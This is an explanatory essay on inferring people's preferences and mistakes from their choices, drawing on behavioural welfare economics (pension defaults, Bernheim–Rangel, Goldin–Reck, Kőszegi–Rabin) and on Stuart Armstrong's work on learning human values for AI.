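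The rule is more informative when inconsistency is limited. Suppose a woman will pay up to £2 for chocolates after seeing a low number and up to £3 after seeing a high one. Under the rule, buying them for £1.50 is better for her than going without, and buying them for £3.50 is worse. The two options are unranked only at prices between £2 and £3. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as such inconsistencies shrink, their rule's conclusions approach those of standard welfare economics.

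They also prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle. If salad were better than soup, soup better than cake and cake better than salad, she could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because under the rule she never takes an option when a better one is available. But the rule can leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose she takes salad over soup, soup over cake and cake over salad, and takes salad when offered all three. Salad is then better than soup, and soup is better than cake, but salad and cake are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

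Any other rule that fills such gaps will sometimes overrule her. If this rule does not rank x above y, she has chosen y at least once when x was available. A rule that does rank x above y therefore implies that what she chose on that occasion was worse for her than x.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not undermine this rule, because the rule is not a method for finding a hidden reward function. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two ways to understand revealed preference. Choices may matter because they are evidence of a person's objectives, or they should guide a planner simply because the person made them. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second view and take no stand on whether people have true utility functions. Bernheim later defended this approach by arguing that economists run into serious conceptual difficulties whether they infer well-being from choices or measure it directly.

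Treating choice as authoritative is a normative assumption, and it has the same drawback as in ordinary revealed preference. If the woman always gave in to cake, the rule would rank cake above salad.

### Which choices to discard

If conflicting choices leave too many options unranked, an economist can discard some of those choices. This can remove conflicts but cannot add any, so the ranking never becomes less complete and often becomes more complete. Whether the new ranking is justified depends on the reasons for discarding those choices.

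Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing and the room is dark. An economist then has good reason to rely on the first choice. They would also discard the choice of an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. They define a *mistake* as a choice made under suspect conditions and contradicted by the person's choices under sound ones. The error is in her understanding of her options, not in what she chose given that understanding.

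This could resolve some pension cases. If an employee stayed enrolled only because she had never heard that she could leave, her choice under opt-out is weak evidence of what she wants, and we can rely on her choice under opt-in instead. It does not help with an employee who understood both policies and followed the default each time. It may not help with the cake either, because the woman at the counter knows what she is buying. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addiction cues distort how the brain forecasts rewards, so choices made in the presence of those cues rest on badly processed information. Extending the argument to cake would require evidence from neuroscience that the same thing happens there.

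They find other grounds for discarding choices less convincing. Asking the woman which of her two choices to respect would only produce another choice from one of the disputed positions, since she would have to answer either before lunch or at the counter. Going by whichever choice she makes more often fails because the answer depends on which occasions one counts, as it did when the observer pooled her lunches. An economist could also keep only the choices that fit a coherent pattern, but any single choice is coherent by itself.

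An earlier difficulty is deciding what counts as an ancillary condition. If "cake chosen at the counter" and "cake ordered in advance" are different goods, the woman's choices never conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would remain if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so colour belongs to the car. If a friend brings the cake, it is no longer "chosen by her at the counter", so a friend who wants guidance from her choices has to treat the time and place of choosing as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists may draw this line differently and will then reach different conclusions.

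### What enrolment figures can show

Even this rule asks for more than an employer usually has. To apply it to an employee, the employer must know what she would do under both policies, and most employees only ever face one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an economist can conclude about a whole workforce when each person chooses only once. They make four assumptions:

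- An employee's preference about joining does not depend on which policy she faces.
- Which employees face which policy has nothing to do with how they would choose.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself, so nobody joins under opt-in but refuses under opt-out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of employees join under opt-out and 40 per cent under opt-in. By the last assumption, the 40 per cent who join when they have to ask would also have joined by default. The 30 per cent who refuse when enrolment is automatic would not have asked to join. The remaining 30 per cent follow the default. So 70 per cent choose consistently, and 40/70 of them, or about 57 per cent, prefer to be enrolled. The employer can work this out without knowing which group most individual employees are in.

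The enrolment figures don't show what the followers prefer. The share of all employees who want the pension could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the followers wants it, to 70 per cent, if they all do. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind, with these assumptions, would give only a range.

The range is much wider without the fourth assumption. Suppose a share c of employees are contrarians, who join only when joining is not the default. They join under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so the share who always join falls to 0.4 − c and the share who never join falls to 0.3 − c. Since c could be as high as 0.3, the share who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority could prefer an option that only a minority choose under either policy. For example, if 40 per cent joined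 under each policy, 40 per cent of employees could be followers, 40 per cent contrarians and 20 per cent people who never join, and all the followers and contrarians might prefer to be in the pension.

It is tempting to apply the 57 per cent to everyone. That requires a further assumption, that people who follow the default are as likely to want the pension as people who don't. Goldin and Reck express the error from a wrong assumption as

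share of everyone = share of the consistent − cov / (proportion who are consistent),

where cov is the covariance between preferring enrolment and choosing consistently. If only 5 of the 30 followers in every hundred employees want the pension, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.085, and the true share is 0.571 − 0.085/0.70 = 0.45. A majority of the consistent employees would then want the pension, but a majority of all employees would not.

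Whether the two groups are alike depends on why people follow defaults. If some people are passive about everything, their passivity may have little to do with how they feel about pensions. But if people go against the default only when it is worth the trouble, the followers are those with least at stake. Suppose the gain from enrolment is normally distributed across employees, and everyone finds the form equally burdensome. The invented figures then imply that 51 per cent of the followers and 55 per cent of all employees would gain from enrolment. An economist can find the bounds without a complete theory of mistakes, but must have at least part of one to get a single number.

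An experiment could narrow the range. Suppose the employer shortens the form for a random half of the staff, and in that half 55 per cent join under opt-out and 45 per cent under opt-in. Then 45 per cent always join, 45 per cent never do and 10 per cent follow the default. The shorter form has turned 20 per cent of the staff from followers of the default into consistent choosers. Only 5 in 20 of these prefer enrolment, far below the 57 per cent among those who chose consistently with the longer form. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment must lie between 45 and 55 per cent. Goldin and Reck call the shorter form a *decision quality instrument*. It works only if it changes how people decide without changing what they want, and if it makes nobody more likely to follow the default.

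### One firm's pension

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm, also studied by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in 2001, that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in April 1998. The employer added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 per cent of salary. Under opt-in, 49.1 per cent of new employees joined, and under opt-out 85.9 per cent did. So 63.2 per cent chose consistently, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to be enrolled.

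| Assumption about employees whose choice depends on the default | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of all employees who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| None, and some may be contrarians | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| None are contrarians | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the pension no more often than consistent employees do | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want it as often as consistent employees do | 77.7% | 77.7% |
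| They want it as often as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They have least at stake within each such group | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The estimates in the last three rows all give a clear majority for enrolment, but the weaker assumptions in the second and third rows do not quite guarantee one. The employer's decision is harder than the last column suggests, because changing the default changes only whether the followers enrol. To know whether opt-out serves them better, the employer has to know how many of them want to enrol, and without further assumptions that could be anywhere from none to all.

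The third row is based on the finding that groups of employees who chose more consistently also contained more people who preferred to enrol in the pension. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This is a good reason to doubt that followers and consistent employees are alike, but the relation between groups may not hold between individuals within a group.

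The four basic assumptions are plausible here, but to different degrees. Employees hired before and after the switch were similar. Every group that Goldin and Reck examined joined more often under opt-out, as one would expect if there were no contrarians, but any group could still contain a few. Some employees might have taken automatic enrolment as advice, but staff hired under opt-in did not move their contributions to the default rate after the firm introduced one.

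The assumption that consistent choosers want what they choose is the most doubtful. If an employee cares too little about her old age whenever she thinks about it, she may refuse the pension under both policies, and the method will count her as preferring to stay out. The estimates imply that most employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to join. They may have been short-sighted, or they may have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, in which case staying out was sensible.

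Goldin and Reck compared groups and found that those with a stronger estimated preference for the pension were much more likely to still be at the firm two years later. This relation explained over 90 per cent of the variation between groups, which they find reassuring. It supports the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first, because young and badly paid employees could be more likely to leave and more short-sighted. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes only the effect of the default. Any other bias remains in the estimated preferences.

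### Fixing some preferences in advance

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin think economists can identify some of these other biases from behaviour if they assume a few obvious preferences. They argue first that economists who assume perfect rationality already rely on assumptions that no choice could confirm. A person's well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she took. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they give the example of someone who always shares with others when she can. She may be glad of the chance to give, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. She makes the same choice in both cases. Economists usually assume that the set of options does not itself affect well-being, and Kőszegi and Rabin accept such assumptions when they are reasonable.

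Their method has three steps. The economist first makes a minimal assumption about a person's preferences, such as that the person wants more money and does not care which way a coin falls, and infers the person's beliefs from her bets. Next, the economist compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, the economist looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

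In the main example, a woman has seen a fair coin land heads three times in a row. She can choose a bet on the next flip that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second. With a fair coin, that bet is as good as one that pays $120 for heads and $85 for tails, which is plainly worse than the first. So she must think tails is more likely. After three tails she bets on heads in the same way, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She apparently believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is due after a run of heads.

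An economist can also measure the belief exactly. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a procedure that draws a number r between 0 and 1 at random and offers the woman a choice of two bets. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability r. If she gives tails a probability of q, the bet on tails wins with probability q(1 − r) and the bet on heads with probability (1 − q)r. The bet on tails is better exactly when q is greater than r, so the value of r at which she switches is q. Both bets have the same prize, so how much she values a dollar or dislikes risk does not affect the result.

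Once the economist knows her mistake, the economist can infer her tastes from her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she is offered two bets. The first gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and the second gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She takes the second, giving up a fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due. After three tails, she gives up a fruit to get oranges on heads. The economist can conclude that she likes oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted that she judged the coin correctly would have to conclude that her taste in fruit depends on the last three flips.

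Kőszegi and Rabin also apply the method to people's beliefs about their own future choices. Suppose someone will later choose between a starter and a full meal, and receives a small payment if she predicts her choice correctly. If she predicts the full meal when she is hungry and the starter when she is full, but later chooses according to how hungry she is then, she has mispredicted herself. Addicts seem to make a similar error. In an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, heroin addicts who were not craving when asked offered less for a future dose of a substitute drug than those who were, although the future situation was the same.

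Bets of this kind, made at breakfast, would show whether the woman at the café foresees what she will do at the counter, but not whether choosing the cake is a mistake. The method is strongest when a belief can be checked against a fact, such as the odds of a coin or what she later ate. There is no comparable fact for checking how much she ought to value cake.

But it could help with the pension. An employer could invite new staff to bet on whether they would still be at the firm in two years. If 60 per cent of those who put their chance of staying at 30 per cent did stay, some of the refusals that Goldin and Reck count as preferences would be based on a false belief.

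A determined sceptic can still reject the first step and say that the gambler may enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads and not mind losing money. Her bets cannot rule this out, and Kőszegi and Rabin reject it because it is "wacky" and explains little else that she does. They are relying on common sense about what people want, as an observer does when he assumes that a chess player wants to win. Economists need some assumptions of this kind even to infer the preferences of perfectly consistent people. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) describe a subject who always picks the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. However many pairs an experimenter has shown him, some preference that ranks 0 above 1 fits all his answers, as long as those two numbers have not come up. If the experimenter assumes in advance that more is better, her estimate approaches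 his true preference as he makes more choices. Chambers and colleagues note that this assumption would be unreasonable for goods like places at different schools, which people rank differently.

Kőszegi and Rabin expect that a theory of mistakes will often have to specify circumstances in which people make none. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) is a recent proposal of this kind, in which a person stops making mistakes once she has experienced the options. That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing between two unfamiliar soups. It helps less with pensions, because an employee finds out what retirement on a small income is like only when it is too late to save. It also helps less with the woman at the counter, who has eaten plenty of cake and may still be making a mistake.

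### The rational chooser inside the person

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the assumption that people have consistent preferences for such methods to recover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they describe how behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and makes it the economist's task to remove the distortion. They find no good psychological reason to believe in such an agent, or to expect that correct reasoning would give a person preferences that never vary with context.

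Suppose the woman takes the salad or the cake, whichever is at the front of the counter. She knows how each tastes and how each affects her health, and she has made no error of logic. She feels more like eating whatever she sees first. An economist can call the position of the dishes irrelevant and ask what she would choose without its influence, but the dishes have to be placed somewhere. Better reasoning might not give her a settled preference, because poor reasoning may not be why her choice varies.

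This objection is most damaging to estimates of what the default-followers want. When Goldin and Reck calculate that 56.1 or 70.9 per cent of them prefer enrolment, they assume each has a preference that the default conceals. Some may have no preference and be content with whatever they are given. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers lack preferences that matter for welfare should use only the figure for consistent employees, 77.7 per cent of whom prefer enrolment. Even that figure depends on which conditions the economist has varied, since an employee who ignores the default might still respond to the wording of the letter.

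Bernheim and Rangel have a more complete reply, because they do not try to reconstruct what a more rational inner agent would want. Where the woman's choices conflict, they report the conflict. They can discard a choice if she misunderstood her options, but they leave any conflicts among her other choices unresolved. They therefore have no advice for the friend who must bring either salad or cake.

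Kőszegi and Rabin claim to find preferences behind mistakes, and they treat utility as a real feature of a person's experience. But their example of a gambler doesn't require assuming a rational agent inside her. She has a false belief about a coin, and if someone corrected it, she would take the better bet for the reasons she already has. The objection about an inner rational agent is stronger when economists extend the idea to temptation, where there may be no false belief to correct.

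A defender of purification could also reply that the inner agent is only a figure of speech. To say that an employee really prefers the pension may just mean that she would choose it if she were well informed and had time to think. This removes the hidden agent, but it requires that her choice under those conditions not depend on the default. If she would still join under opt-out and stay out under opt-in after a long and careful talk with an adviser, the definition does not determine which she prefers. How many of the followers are like this is an empirical question, and the enrolment figures contain no information about it.

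Sugden had already proposed in 2004 that economists should value people's opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. By that standard, an employer is wrong to ban the pension or make it compulsory. The standard gives much less guidance on choosing between opt-in and opt-out enrolment, since both leave employees free to join or stay out.

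## Using testimony, shared judgement and the inner workings of the mind

An employer who cannot tell from enrolment figures which employees want the pension could ask them. Most of the methods so far use only choices, but people also explain themselves, regret what they did and judge one another's behaviour. Scientists can also measure some of what happens in people's brains.

### What people say they want

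The woman who ordered salad in advance and took cake at the counter later tells a friend that she shouldn't have had the cake, and the friend concludes that it was a lapse. To the sceptic, her remark is more behaviour to explain. Her policy includes how she answers questions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything she would say about her lunches. A love of cake, combined with a planner that makes her misreport her tastes, fits the remark as well as the friend's reading does.

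The strength of the remark as evidence depends on how often she would make it in each case. Suppose the observer thinks the cake was equally likely to be a lapse or the better lunch for her. If she would say this after 80 per cent of lapses but after only 20 per cent of cakes that were good for her, her remark raises the odds of a lapse to 4 to 1. If she apologises for cake equally often either way, because her friends expect it, the odds stay even. These percentages describe how her words depend on her values, so they are part of her planner, and the observer cannot learn them from a longer record of her remarks.

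The friend has assumed that she is sincere and that she understands her own mind. Either assumption can be false. People lie about what embarrasses them, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases.

In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers an obvious fix, which is to label examples of lies and half-truths and train a machine to discount similar statements. He objects that the labels are human statements too. Someone who falsely denies being a racist may also falsely insist that the denial was honest, and if other people supply the labels, their biases affect the labels instead. He thinks a machine trained on a great many statements about values, and on statements about those statements, would be somewhat useful. But he expects it to fail badly in unusual cases, so he would not accept its conclusions as the definition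 of what people value.

Still, the assumption that people are usually sincere and informed about everyday matters is easier to defend than most of the earlier ones, and it covers thousands of situations at once. An observer can also test part of it when he knows someone's aims. If a chess player calls one of her moves a blunder, he can use a chess program to check whether she is right. But this doesn't show that she is equally good at recognising her mistakes about cake. The same problem arose when the observer tried to infer from her overconfidence at chess that she was overconfident about careers.

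### Regret and reflection

The feeling of regret, as distinct from formal regret, seems especially informative because it concerns mistakes directly. Armstrong suggests "stated regret is accurate" as a possible normative assumption. If the woman regrets the cake, an observer who accepts this assumption concludes that she values something she lost by having it.

People can regret an outcome without having made a mistake. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a clear morning and gets soaked, her regret at getting wet suggests that she likes to be dry, but not that she planned badly. If she says she knew at the time that she should have taken the umbrella, she is describing a fault in her own planning. Armstrong thinks regrets of this kind help people see themselves as partly irrational. In another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he compares regret to the error signal in a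 machine that learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened.

Regrets can conflict just as choices do. The woman may regret the cake at two o'clock, but on days when she ordered salad in advance, she may regret the salad at one o'clock while her friends eat cake. The observer then has to decide which regret to trust. He could ask what she would endorse after plenty of time to reflect with full information. A critic of Armstrong, commenting on a later post, offered roughly this as a working definition of someone's values, and admitted that nobody can use it while still reflecting.

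The conditions under which people reflect can also affect what they conclude. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. A good argument for their original answer might have changed them back. If the woman's considered view of cake depends on which argument she hears last, there is no single view for the observer to find.

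Armstrong also suggests treating certain statements as privileged, meaning that an observer takes them as roughly true because of the circumstances in which someone makes them. For example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. He acknowledges that we choose such circumstances through introspection and our own understanding of other people. An observer without that understanding would not know which speaker to believe.

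### Deciding which influences matter

People rely on the same understanding when they call something a bias. Armstrong points out that nobody thinks him irrational for preferring cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch, because time of day and appetite seem good reasons to want different food. People think someone irrational if her choice changes for a reason that shouldn't matter. The rules of logic require her to choose consistently in equivalent situations, but they do not determine which situations are equivalent.

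He illustrates this with three versions of an experiment on anchoring, the bias in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay.

- In the original version, people offer more for a product after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one.
- In a second version, the seller compliments some people and insults others. Armstrong expects that those who receive compliments would offer more.
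- In a third version, the participants also know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

In all three cases, something other than the product changes the price. Yet Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between. He argues that people understand themselves through stories about a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, and that an insult fits into such a story while a random number does not. He concedes that these stories are inconsistent and vague, and that other cultures would resolve the difficulties differently.

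A commenter on the post applied the same reasoning to the *money pump*, a series of trades that someone accepts one by one but that together only make her poorer. If she enjoys making the trades, she is paying for entertainment, though economists often treat accepting them as proof of irrationality. The commenter concluded that we call this behaviour a bias because people do not generally value the trades themselves, and that we learn this from psychology, since a policy alone does not contain that information.

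### How far people's judgements agree

Armstrong proposes that observers borrow the understanding people already have of one another instead of deriving it from first principles. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he describes inferring values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People agree much more often than chance would predict that someone is angry, for example, or that being drunk impairs judgement. If researchers could extract the assumptions behind such judgements and build them into a machine, it could interpret anyone's behaviour roughly as another person would.

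The studies by Miller and by Slovic and Tversky, and those on the order of survey questions, show that these assumptions also vary, even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not think an observer can simply adopt the woman's own view of her mistakes, which might have been different if her recent experience had been.

The variation in people's judgements may matter less in simple cases. Miller's American and Indian participants explained the same acts differently, but two people can disagree about why a man shouted and still agree that he was angry. The Allais paradox is a hard problem that decision theorists disagree about too. People are likely to agree most about pain, anger and drunkenness, and less about whether a healthy adult who eats cake is making a mistake, which is the kind of case where an observer most needs help.

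In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong attributes the agreement to an "empathy module" that people share. The same module leads them to see motives in the weather, the stars and the stock market. If it were weaker, people would make fewer of these errors but more errors about each other. He infers that the module is a product of human evolution and not of logic, so humans and aliens would misread each other's motives however much each side knew.

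A commenter replied that no special module is necessary. People learn what a doorknob is from a few clear examples, and aliens could learn what human motivation is in the same way. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. The commenter then described a new factory worker who learns what a colleague means by calling a machine "flooping", because the word usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. Aliens could likewise learn from labelled examples what it is to want to take a walk or to want acceptance, and then form a general concept of wanting. There would be borderline cases, but the concept would match ours in the clear ones.

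The commenter did not claim to contradict the theorem. The proposal is consistent with it because whoever labels the examples supplies the normative assumption. The remaining dispute is over how many labels a learner needs and how far it can safely generalise from them. If people would disagree about how to label the woman's cake, more examples of clear cases may not help.

### How people infer one another's motives

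Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured the assumptions people start with and how they revise them. In their experiments, a chooser picked one of two ways to divide points between herself and another player, who had no say. Participants also predicted what choosers would do, and then saw the actual choice. The chooser was sometimes a program whose preferences the experimenters had set and sometimes another participant.

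A simplified version of one of their formulas gives the value of a division to the chooser as

U = s × (own points) + k × (other's points) − e × (points behind) − g × (points ahead),

where s is self-interest, k is altruism, e is envy and g is guilt. A single choice often fits several motives. Suppose that one chooser is altruistic (s = 1, k = 0.6) and another feels guilty about being ahead (s = 1, g = 0.4), with the other weights at zero. (These numbers are invented.)

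| Choice (own points, other's points) | Altruistic chooser | Guilty chooser |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) or (4, 1) | 4.8 or 4.6: takes (3, 3) | 3 or 2.8: takes (3, 3) |
| (2, 4) or (3, 2) | 4.4 or 4.2: takes (2, 4) | 2 or 2.6: takes (3, 2) |

Both of them share equally when the alternative is (4, 1), but only the altruist will accept fewer points than the other player in order to help them. Stanley and colleagues therefore varied the points by drawing every payoff at random from 1 to 5.

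A Bayesian model predicted the participants' guesses best. In this model, an observer starts with probabilities for each weight and updates them after every choice, assuming that choosers follow softmax. The model did better than non-Bayesian models and better than more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types, such as selfish or generous. This suggests that people treat each other's motives as matters of degree.

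The participants' starting assumptions were partly wrong, which shows that a common assumption can be mistaken. They correctly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves, and the choosers weighed their own points roughly nine times as heavily as a stranger's. But the participants expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the estimates from actual choices showed the reverse.

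A machine that copied people's assumptions would copy this error too, but it could correct it by watching more choices, because the error leads to wrong predictions. Watching more choices would not correct a shared error about which choices are mistakes. Stanley and colleagues also rely on softmax for their own estimates, so they count a chooser who regularly gives up points as caring about guilt or altruism, even if she privately considers her generosity a weakness.

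### Inferring values from other values

People also have opinions about values that nobody has ever acted on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he knows nothing about the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions. De Font-Reaulx infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as his health. He argues that most of our values are connected in this way, because we value many things as means to other things.

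His formula gives the value of an outcome o as its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about. Suppose that Miriam thinks her chance of catching flu is 10 per cent with a vaccination and 30 per cent without one, and that flu is worth −50 to her. (The example is his and the numbers are not.) If she does not care about vaccination in itself, being vaccinated is worth

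0.1 × (−50) − 0.3 × (−50) = 10.

An observer who sees her get vaccinated and knows what she believes can also infer that she minds having flu, provided he rules out that she likes injections.

This kind of inference can also reveal mistakes. If an observer knows that a shopper, Ben, hates anchovies and sees him take a tin of them, it becomes more likely that Ben thought he was buying tuna. De Font-Reaulx argues that methods which represent values only as a list of utilities lose this information, because the list does not include why Miriam values a vaccination.

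The inference needs correct starting values, and any error in them carries over to the values it infers. If the observer gets the sign wrong and thinks flu is worth +50 to Miriam, the same formula values a vaccination at −10. The observer can still predict that she gets vaccinated by also assuming that she aims at whatever she values less. So a reversed planner-reward pair remains just as consistent with her behaviour after the observer has filled in all the connections. Under De Font-Reaulx's assumption that people pursue what they value, his method lets an observer learn much more from each choice. He leaves open what a helper should do about a smoker who would not want to smoke if he knew the risks.

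### Two programs that make the same call

Armstrong's best-known example of evidence from inside an agent is a poker player called Alice. He credits the original puzzle to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice has four tens and can lose only if her opponent, Bob, has a straight flush. Bob has raised the bet with great confidence, and she must call (match his bet) or fold (give up the hand). She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and think he will like her better if he wins. In the second case, she wants to lose as much money as possible.

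| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob's affection and expect to lose. Asking her may not help, because people have strong reasons not to be fully frank about poker or romance.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong imagines that Alice is a program that anyone can read. It has two ways to estimate her chance of winning. One, h₁, compares her cards with a random hand, and the other, h₂, goes by Bob's behaviour. The program combines them as

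P(win) = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

where a is between 0 and 1, and then compares the result with 0.5. Suppose that h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. One version of Alice looks only at the cards (a = 1) and calls if P(win) is above 0.5. Another looks only at Bob (a = 0) and calls if P(win) is below 0.5. Both call, but someone who reads the programs would conclude that one is trying to win and the other is trying to lose.

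With a weak hand the two programs might act differently, so observing more behaviour would also separate them. A small change, which is not Armstrong's, makes them agree on every hand. Let x be a good estimate of Alice's chance of winning. One program calls when x is above 0.5. The other calculates 1 − x, labels the result "chance of winning", and calls when it is below 0.5. If we accept this label, the second program misjudges every hand and wants to lose. But we could equally say that the label is wrong, and that the program correctly estimates its chance of losing and wants to avoid losing.

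Armstrong raises this problem himself by asking how we know that h₂ is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, a number based on his confidence could mean the opposite of what its name suggests. Armstrong proposes looking at how the number changes. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, and rises when Alice's cards are better, it is reasonable to treat it as an estimate of her chance of winning. By this test, the number 1 − x is an estimate of her chance of losing, because it falls when her cards improve.

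The test assumes that what an agent learns is roughly true, which is close to Davidson's assumption about speakers' beliefs. Armstrong gives an example where it fails. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to direct Alice to the word "dolphin", but she consults her picture of his associations and chooses "New York", which is on the coast. Her picture gets worse each time she learns more about him. This part of her program seems designed to lose if we look at it alone. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, we can still conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing. Reading a program this way takes judgement, and Armstrong claims only that a rich enough program leaves few sensible interpretations.

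### Proto-preferences

Armstrong applies this approach to people and arrives at what he calls *proto-preferences*. People often imagine part of a real or possible situation and label some of the actions or outcomes in it as better or worse than others. The imagined situation together with its label is a proto-preference. At breakfast the woman imagines her afternoon after each possible lunch and labels salad as better. At the counter she imagines the taste and labels cake as better. If she also imagines being someone who resists cake and labels that as better, she has a proto-preference about her own preferences, or a *meta-preference*.

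Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly, because it concerns what can be inferred from a policy, and two people with the same policy can have different labels in their heads. But a description of what happens in someone's head does not include the claim that these labels are what she values. Armstrong's earlier example of the agent whose button-pressing changes when someone flips a switch showed that even an agent's complete algorithm can fit several accounts of its values. He therefore adds the claim that the labels are her values as an explicit normative assumption. The assumption is plausible, since it is hard to see what a person's values could be if they had no connection with what she judges to be better.

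His research agenda for turning these labels into a single utility function was the subject of a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda has the following steps:

1. Find the person's labels, including those she would form if someone asked her a short question. The questions must not put her in an unusual state of mind, because asking can create a preference that was not there before.
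2. Work out what the parts of each imagined situation refer to in the world.
3. Group similar labels, extend them to new situations, and give each a weight according to how strongly she holds it.
4. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower these weights, and add up the results.

Suppose that the woman's label in favour of salad has an invented weight of 3 and her label in favour of cake has an invented weight of 4. The sum favours cake. If the rules let her wish to care more about her health raise the weight of salad by half, to 4.5, the sum favours salad. If they let it raise the weight by only a quarter, to 3.75, the sum still favours cake. Her views about how to combine her preferences might help to choose between these rules, but she may never have formed any.

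Armstrong accepts that the synthesis can be done in many ways. He hopes that the differences will not matter much and that every reasonable version will avoid disasters, partly because people themselves would label those disasters as bad. He later tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them. When he published the agenda, he gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe artificial intelligence, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

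### Which models and labels belong to the person

The critic who offered the definition based on reflection challenged Armstrong in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Armstrong had written that researchers did not need a principled solution to the problem because they could extract the assumptions people already make about each other. The critic answered that this was no easier than finding people's values. An observer who studies how the friend interprets the woman has to separate the friend's real standards from his mistakes in applying them. If the friend thinks she values cake but would conclude on reflection that she values salad, the observer needs to know how the friend's thinking falls short. To learn this from the friend's behaviour, the observer would need a planner for the friend.

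Armstrong replied that the assumptions would at least be reusable, since someone who had them could learn anyone's values. The critic agreed that this might save work but saw no conceptual progress. Armstrong conceded that he had phrased the claim poorly and that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than finding their proto-preferences. He still held that proto-preferences can be found, because finding them means discovering how people model their own situations.

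The critic asked how that could be true, given that Armstrong had helped prove that preferences are not identifiable. Armstrong answered with the definition above and the point about looking inside the algorithm, but admitted that he did not have a full definition. The critic found this "usefully specific" but still had several objections.

One problem was that someone has to decide which models and labels are the woman's own. When she thinks about her friend, her model of him contains his view that cake is better, and that label is in her brain even though it isn't her preference. Someone also has to decide whether a reflex, such as reaching for the cake as soon as she sees it, expresses a value. Armstrong replied that he counted people's attitudes to their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves. He did not address the labels inside her model of someone else. An observer could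 probably tell many of her own labels from her friend's by their effects, since hers usually guide what she does and his usually guide what she expects him to do. But this again assumes that her own labels guide her choices properly.

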